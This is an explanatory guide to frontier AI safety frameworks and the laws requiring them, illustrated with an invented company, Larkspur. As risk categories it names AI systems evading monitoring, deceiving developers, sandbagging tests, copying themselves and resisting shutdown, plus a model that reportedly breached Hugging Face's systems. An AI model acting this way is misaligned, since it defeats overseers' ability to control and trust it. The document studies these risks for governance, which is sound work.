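# Responsible AI development planning: what governance and safety plans look like in practice

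## What an AI safety plan is and where such plans came from

An AI safety plan is a document that sets out what harm an AI system might do, how the organisation responsible will check for it, what protections it will put in place, and who decides whether the work goes ahead. The best-known plans come from the companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three are safety frameworks, the general name for a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models.

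Here, a developer is a company that trains a model, and a deployer is anyone who puts a model to use, often someone else's. A hospital that runs its appointment line on an OpenAI model is a deployer, and its plan will focus much more on missed appointments and patient records than on weapons.

The word "severe" excludes most everyday problems with AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies handle much smaller failures, such as a chatbot promising a customer the wrong refund, under other policies.

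### If the model can do X

Most frameworks are based on rules of the form "if a model can do X, then Y must be in place before Z." Suppose a company called Larkspur is training a general-purpose model and worries that it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Larkspur writes a rule that if the model can guide someone with basic biology training through making a known pathogen, the company must have filters against such requests and strong protection for the model's files before anyone outside the company can use the model.

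In that rule, X is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which protections become required. Y is the set of safeguards, which are any measures that lower the chance of harm, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers and guarding it against theft. Z is whatever has to wait for those safeguards.

Larkspur now tests the model, which fails at half the steps. Those failures are weak evidence of safety if the testers asked only once, so they work harder at elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. They give it a search tool, let it try each step fifty times and keep the best answer. The model now succeeds, and the rule applies. Larkspur builds its filters and estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It compares this with its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it has said it will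 accept. Ideally a company states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, for example a one in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people.

Somebody at Larkspur then objects that a competitor's model already gives the same help, so releasing Larkspur's would change very little. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including competitors' models. It may well be correct. But every company can make the same argument about its competitors, and by that reasoning no company's safeguards are worth the effort.

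If Larkspur still wants to go ahead, it can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It can ask people outside the company to assess its risk claims, which is called external review. It can also choose a staged release, opening the model first to forty vetted laboratories, then to paying customers, then to everybody, with a decision at each step. It publishes a system card with the model, which reports the tests and safeguards.

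Larkspur's rule covers only outside users, though, so it doesn't apply to the company's own engineers, who have been using the model for months. Using a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, is called internal deployment.

OpenAI's actual rules for biology show one way to close this gap. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then requires strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. At that level the rule also applies during training, and OpenAI commits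 to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

If-then rules are attractive because people who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive can still agree on the same rule, since it requires nothing until a model crosses the line. But telling when a model has crossed it has turned out to be harder than the if-then form suggests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that they would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they could. In practice, the condition has shifted from "if the model can do X" to "if we cannot show that it can't", which is more cautious and leaves more to judgement.

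### From pledges to published frameworks

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to test their models before release, partly with outside experts. The commitments did not specify which test results, if any, should hold back a release.

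Earlier plans lacked thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a policy built around them in 2023 (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind presented its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*).

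A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. These commitments went much further than the White House text, but there was still no penalty for breaking them.

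The deadline had a visible effect in February 2025. Google DeepMind published the second edition of its framework on 4 February and praised the Seoul commitments in the announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks the same month, and xAI published a draft. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, released a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. METR lists twelve developers with published policies. Bengio and colleagues also count twelve, but their figure covers companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

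In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found several places where it had fallen short of it. According to its public log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026), the company had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of many attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, because the available methods could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, though this is a self-assessment. It then lengthened the testing interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush, and made the policy more flexible.

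One can read that episode as honest record-keeping or as a company loosening a rule it had found inconvenient, and both readings have some merit. The missing elicitation matters much more than the three days, because a threshold doesn't protect anyone if the tests understate what the model can do.

Until recently all of this was voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still called its policy voluntary when it published a complete rewrite in February 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have begun to require written frameworks from the developers they cover. In response, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document on 28 May, describing it as an account of how the company's practices align with those legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

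### What the frameworks share and where they part

The companies use different terms, but their frameworks look much alike. Each company picks a few severe risks, sets thresholds for them, commits to testing its models against those thresholds, and ties safeguards and security measures to the results. METR also found that companies intended to explore some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or third party, and expected to revise their policies as they learned more.

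The three companies with the strongest public models have four main frameworks between them.

| Company | Document | Edition and date | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation (exploratory); AI research and misalignment |
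| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

Other developers' first editions covered different sets of risks. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Microsoft's also covered advanced autonomy and Amazon's also covered automated AI research. xAI's draft covered malicious use and loss of control, and the Shanghai framework also included large-scale persuasion.

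Biological weapons appear on every list. The companies are least sure about manipulation, meaning the use of a model to shift what people believe and do. Google DeepMind sets only an exploratory threshold for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, includes manipulation as a risk but argues that monitoring after release will often deal with it better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since an influence campaign is hard to stage in a laboratory, but it leaves OpenAI with no clear condition that would trigger a set response to this risk.

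The threshold for counting a harm can differ even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Reading only one of the two gives the wrong idea of what OpenAI plans for.

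Companies can also set quite different thresholds for the same risk, so a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. All three companies, for example, worry about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. One of OpenAI's two tests for its Critical level is a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), Google DeepMind's lower threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure.

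Google DeepMind's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The April 2026 edition of its safety plan added Tracked Capability Levels below some of them, for harm that is significant but not severe. The company also uses an alert threshold just below each critical level as an early warning.

These documents change quickly, and not always towards more caution. Google DeepMind lists four editions between May 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic issued five between February and July 2026, most of them small revisions. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing the model. In 2026 Google DeepMind instead raised the security it recommends at its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, specifically to guard against insiders. Anyone who cites a framework should therefore give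 the edition and take the text from the company's own site.

OpenAI's main document is the oldest of the four and the most likely to change next. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the text dates back to 2023. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, with safeguards across training as well as deployment. It was still working on that approach on 28 September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue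 *any* frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. If OpenAI adopts that as a rule, the Z in its plan will no longer be mainly the release.

### The order of the work

A developer who has to write such a plan will go through roughly these steps:

1. Find out which laws apply and what they require the plan to contain.
2. Choose the severe risks to plan for, work out how each harm could come about, and set the thresholds.
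3. Test the model against the thresholds during training and before release, with serious effort at elicitation.
4. Choose safeguards for each threshold and collect evidence that they hold up against people trying to defeat them.
5. Decide who gets access first, and what has to be true before the next group does.
6. Compare the residual risk with the risk tolerance, then proceed, delay or stop.
7. Name the people who answer for each decision, and settle how staff raise concerns and how the company reports incidents.
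8. Give outsiders enough access to check the risk assessment.

The company repeats the sixth step each time it widens access or learns something new about the model. A deployer can rarely do the second, third and fourth steps at the developer's scale, so it starts from the developer's system card and tests the model in the specific setting where it plans to use it.

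## What the law requires a developer's plan to contain

Before setting any thresholds, a developer has to know which laws will govern its plan, and four matter most. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois act's framework and audit duties don't apply until 2028. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

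SB 53 is the model for the other two state laws, and it was a compromise. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, as a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Lawmakers then drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles rest on an ethos of "trust but verify", to write SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one draft required annual outside audits of companies, with a delay so that the new auditing industry could grow, but the final Act does not require audits.

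### Who has to comply

The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can exceed the threshold well after its main training run. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same computing and revenue figures.

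Only large frontier developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, only the large developers can be fined for breaking these rules.

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

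The law makes an exception for information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose model. Larkspur, the invented company from the previous section, could not claim this exception by showing that a competitor's model gives the same information.

The EU's AI Act is broader. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that governments agree on the broad outline of frontier regulation but not on definitions and scope, and the tenfold difference in thresholds is a good example of that disagreement.

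### What the framework must cover

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten things:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards in response to the results
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
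5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. running the internal governance that makes all this happen
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets round oversight

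New York and Illinois copied the list almost word for word. The list closely matches what the voluntary frameworks usually contain, so a company that already had a serious framework would have had little to add.

The company decides what to write for each item on the list. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained, SB 53 doesn't specify what standards or methods a framework must use, but once the company has written them down, it has to follow them. In terms of the if-then rule, the law requires the company to have an X and a Y, and lets it choose both. SB 53 itself doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. Releasing a model that crosses a threshold violates the Act only if Larkspur has committed in its framework to holding such a model back.

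A California framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, whereas a New York one must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it, a small change in wording that could have large effects. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the office can make rules. The statute allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it could eventually clarify what "in detail" requires.

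Illinois requires an annual independent audit, a requirement that California dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the point where Illinois goes well beyond the other two states. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or be paid based on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports on whether the company has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

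The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties briefly. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another adequate way of complying.

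The Code requires much more than the states do when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. A signatory must write down and justify its criteria for an acceptable risk, and may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if the risk meets them. The company still chooses the criteria, but it must apply them during development as well as at release.

The table sets the four regimes side by side.

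| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Compute line | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ (presumption) |
| Revenue line for a framework | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
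| Framework | Ten topics, reviewed yearly | Same topics "in detail", reviewed yearly | Same topics, reviewed and audited yearly | Risk tiers, acceptance criteria, safeguards and responsibilities, reviewed yearly |
| Published | Framework; changes and reasons within 30 days; a report with each new model | As California | As California, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
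| Filed with the regulator | Internal-use risk summaries, normally every three months; incident reports | As California, plus an ownership and contact statement every two years | As California, plus an ownership and contact statement every year | Full framework; a report on each model; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
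| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three state laws lets a regulator take a model off the market because it is dangerous.

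### What the public sees and what only regulators see

The state laws require publication of the framework and a transparency report for each new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains all this counts as a transparency report. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

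Only regulators see the summaries of risk from internal use, which in California go to the Office of Emergency Services. These summaries matter because they are the only regular reports on models that the company may never release. The states exempt them, and the incident reports, from public records laws. Each state will publish an annual digest of incidents without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

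Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident: harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, theft of model weights that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

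The EU Code's list of reportable incidents differs from SB 53's. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory would have to report the theft to the EU within five days. Under SB 53, the theft alone would not require a report to California, which is a strange gap for a model that cost $1 billion or more to build.

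### Larkspur's calendar

Suppose Larkspur approves a training run on 1 October 2026. It plans 8 × 10²⁵ operations of initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The total crosses the American threshold, though neither stage would alone. Larkspur and an affiliate together earned $440 million in 2025 and $550 million in 2026. The company operates only in California, has signed the EU Code, and will release the model in the EU and all three states on 15 March 2027.

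| Date | What Larkspur must do |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2026 | Notify the European Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| 12 November 2026 | Confirm its framework under the EU Code, four weeks after notifying, then give the Commission's AI Office the full text within five business days |
| 1 January 2027 | Have a framework online for California, and start the three-monthly summaries of internal-use risk |
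| By 15 March 2027 | File ownership and contact statements in New York and Illinois and pay its share of the regulators' costs; make sure its framework is detailed enough for New York |
| 15 March 2027 | Publish a transparency report, with its risk summaries in machine-readable form for Illinois; give the AI Office its report on the model |
| 1 January 2028 | Have a framework that meets Illinois law, and begin annual independent audits |

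Under California's SB 53, Larkspur becomes a frontier developer in October but a large one only on January 1, 2027, because the revenue test covers the previous calendar year. SB 53 gives it no grace period, so it needs to write the framework before its 2026 revenue figures are final. If Larkspur had staff in New York who developed or ran the model there, the New York statement would be due earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's guide, lists the Illinois disclosure statement and whistleblower duties as starting in January 2027. The Illinois statute sets no later date for transparency and incident reports, so a cautious company would be ready with those by then too.

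At 9 a.m. on 1 June 2027, an engineer finds that the model has been hiding some of its actions from Larkspur's monitoring software, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Larkspur must report this to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 4 June and to California by 16 June. In practice, it would write one report by the earliest deadline and send it to all three states.

If Larkspur's 2026 revenue had been $490 million, no state would require it to have a framework, but its EU duties would be the same.

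### Washington and Beijing

The United States has no federal law of this kind. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Only a court or Congress can overturn a state law, so the order cannot do so by itself.

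Illinois passed its bill almost unanimously despite the threat, with Republican votes. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, responded that "we're pretty independent" (Fortune, 2026). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few developers will build a separate product for the other 60%, so Davis Wright Tremaine is probably right to call the three laws a de facto national standard.

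A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and override state and local laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) noted that nobody had formally introduced it.

California and New York may accept an equivalent federal standard in place of their own incident reporting rules. Illinois accepts one in place of its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. A federal law without that requirement could replace the Illinois Act only by overriding it.

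China regulates AI mainly when a service reaches the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow rules on content. Those whose services could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety supervision. A national AI safety governance framework, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons misuse and loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance. None of these requires a developer to publish capability thresholds or its results against them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework does set thresholds, but it is voluntary.

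### Why companies now keep two documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI made the same split in May 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework is both its official SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code, which implies that there is a third, fuller document for EU regulators.

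OpenAI's practical reason is that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold, and covers practices that go beyond current requirements. The legal document has to follow other people's definitions. For example, it includes harmful manipulation, which is missing from the state definitions but is one of the four risks the EU Code requires signatories to assess.

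OpenAI does not mention a less flattering reason for having two documents. Under all three state laws, a company that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation. Breaking a promise in the legal document can therefore lead to a fine, and the company must publish any material change to that document, with a justification, within 30 days. A promise in the voluntary document carries much less legal weight, so a competent lawyer would advise putting firm duties in the legal document and ambitions in the voluntary one.

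OpenAI's two texts fit this pattern in places. They use essentially the same tests for biological and chemical weapons, with the Frontier Governance Framework's second and third tiers matching the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. But the Preparedness Framework has OpenAI halt development at Critical, while the mitigation section of the Frontier Governance Framework promises only that OpenAI will not *deploy* a model whose residual risk is too high. That section says a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", but it does not explicitly promise that OpenAI will stop developing a model whose risk is too high.

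OpenAI's document also covers internal use more narrowly than SB 53 does. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and mentions models that circumvent oversight as one example. OpenAI's document applies to internal models "in some cases", and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight.

SB 53 can still apply to the voluntary document. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company advertised a voluntary policy that it had stopped following without saying so, the Attorney General could bring a case.

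### Do the laws reward vague promises?

If the law holds a company to its own commitments, vague commitments carry the least legal risk. A company that promises fifty attempts at every test task and results within three months can clearly break that promise. A company that promises "appropriate" testing at "regular" intervals could take a month longer and remain compliant. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late. If the same deadline had been in an SB 53 framework, Anthropic would have been admitting a violation.

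OpenAI's compliance document is vague in places. It describes the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI also promises "appropriate" safeguards that reduce risk to "acceptable" levels, but the document's section on accepting risk gives no number for what is acceptable. Some of this vagueness is fair, since assessing these models takes judgement, and the capability tiers are fairly concrete. But it would be very hard to prove in court that OpenAI had broken the vaguer promises.

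Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and concluded that the law provides disclosure of intent, whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capability and verified compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies do what they wrote, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

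The fullest reply comes from Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe a dilemma. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may be wrong by the time they take effect, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 handles this by trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The evidence then informs better rules. (Since the work was done, one of the report's writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.)

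Others defend the law on similar grounds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports are valuable because they let regulators follow a company over time. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

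There is a good case for trusting developers to set the details of their own plans. If a legislature had written detailed test requirements in 2025, they would have been designed for models that were out of date within a year. Making the frameworks public also discourages vagueness, because anyone can compare two of them and see which company has committed to less.

The case that California verifies developers' claims is much weaker. Its Office of Emergency Services receives and reads reports, but SB 53 doesn't give it the power to test a model, inspect a company or reject a framework as not detailed enough. Singer and colleagues partly concede this. They list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make, and they want the state to strengthen the system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

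The Illinois audit will fix part of this from 2028. An auditor with unredacted documents can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which the public can't do by reading its website. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A company with an empty framework could therefore pass every year. If anything, audits make precise promises riskier, because a breach is more likely to be discovered.

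New York's requirement of detail is the only one of these state provisions aimed directly at vagueness, and it will do little unless the new office is willing to tell a company that its framework isn't detailed enough. California may also revisit SB 53. In August 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies the law was written to regulate, called on the state to amend it.

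## Choosing which risks to plan for and where to set the thresholds

The state laws require large developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but let each developer choose its own. The developer starts with a long list of things that could go wrong and picks the few that belong in its plan. It then works out how a model could cause each one and decides what level of capability should trigger action.

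### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI has published its criteria for picking risks, which draw partly on Meta's framework. It tracks a capability, which means measuring it for each major release and preparing safeguards in advance, only if the risk meets all five:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can describe a chain of causes that leads from the model to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests exist, or could exist, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
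3. **Severe.** The harm would be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, the same people could not do the same thing at that scale or cost, using tools like those available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a workable way to stop or repair it.

A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen meets all five criteria. A model that writes convincing scam emails probably doesn't, because criminals already write them and victims can often recover.

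Unlike the other criteria, measurability depends on the state of testing and not on how bad the harm would be. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025, explaining that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that materials are very hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Those are reasonable explanations for why OpenAI can't write a good threshold, but weaker reasons for thinking that the world doesn't need one.

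OpenAI moved these weapons to a second list, called Research Categories, for risks that need more study. The list also includes models that act for long periods without direction, models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that undermine their safeguards, and sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than in real use. Sandbagging matters to every other risk on both lists because it can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI proposes to find a way of testing that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities.

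Criteria like these can only sort risks that somebody has already thought of. Stelling, Murray and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found that most contain almost no commitment to look for unknown risks. Google does promise in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to keep assessing whether new kinds of severe risk are emerging. A developer could do more by paying outside experts to explore a new model without a fixed list of dangers and report anything that alarms them.

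### How the lists differ

The table compares the three companies' own lists with the four risks that the EU Code requires its signatories to assess.

| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | One critical level and one lower, tracked level | Required |
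| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only since 2025 | No threshold | Same levels as biological weapons | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds | No threshold | One critical level | Required |
| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | One critical level, exploratory | Required |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold | Two critical levels | Part of loss of control, in OpenAI's reading |
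| Models that escape or undermine control | Research only | One threshold, for sabotage | One tracked level | Required |

The most surprising gap is that Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. This may be because Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, a higher bar than OpenAI's. Anthropic still has to plan for some cyberattacks because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes them, and the company keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

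OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold for cyber ability, and its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. High cyber ability is the only condition in OpenAI's framework that calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, before large-scale use inside the company. The reasoning is that a model skilled at hacking might break out of the software meant to contain and monitor it. These safeguards therefore depend heavily on where the High cyber threshold is set, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 edition, expressed moderate worry about the framework's thresholds, especially that one.

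The companies have also changed how they divide up the risk of losing control. OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as a single category. In 2025 it kept AI self-improvement on the main list and moved self-copying and long-range autonomy to the research list, because it thought the threat models for those two weren't mature enough. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a tracked level for models that can learn enough about their surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

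Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive people. A model could therefore cross the threshold without changing, if a company gave it more access. That makes sense, because a model with no access to a company's training systems can't tamper with the next model.

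### From a harm to a threshold

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it, and what stops them now. Google DeepMind sets its critical levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and finding the smallest set of abilities a model would need to help someone follow them. Larkspur could do the same for biological weapons in six steps.

1. **Choose an actor and a harm.** Larkspur picks one person with basic biology training who wants to kill at least a thousand people with a known pathogen. A government programme would need its own threat model, since it already employs experts.
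2. **Divide the path into stages.** OpenAI's tests use five: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.
3. **Find what stops this person today.** Larkspur's biologists conclude that ideas are easy to come by, and that most novices would fail at practical work because they couldn't tell what had gone wrong.
4. **Ask which obstacles a model could remove.** It can't provide a laboratory or steady hands, but it might diagnose mistakes as an experienced colleague would.
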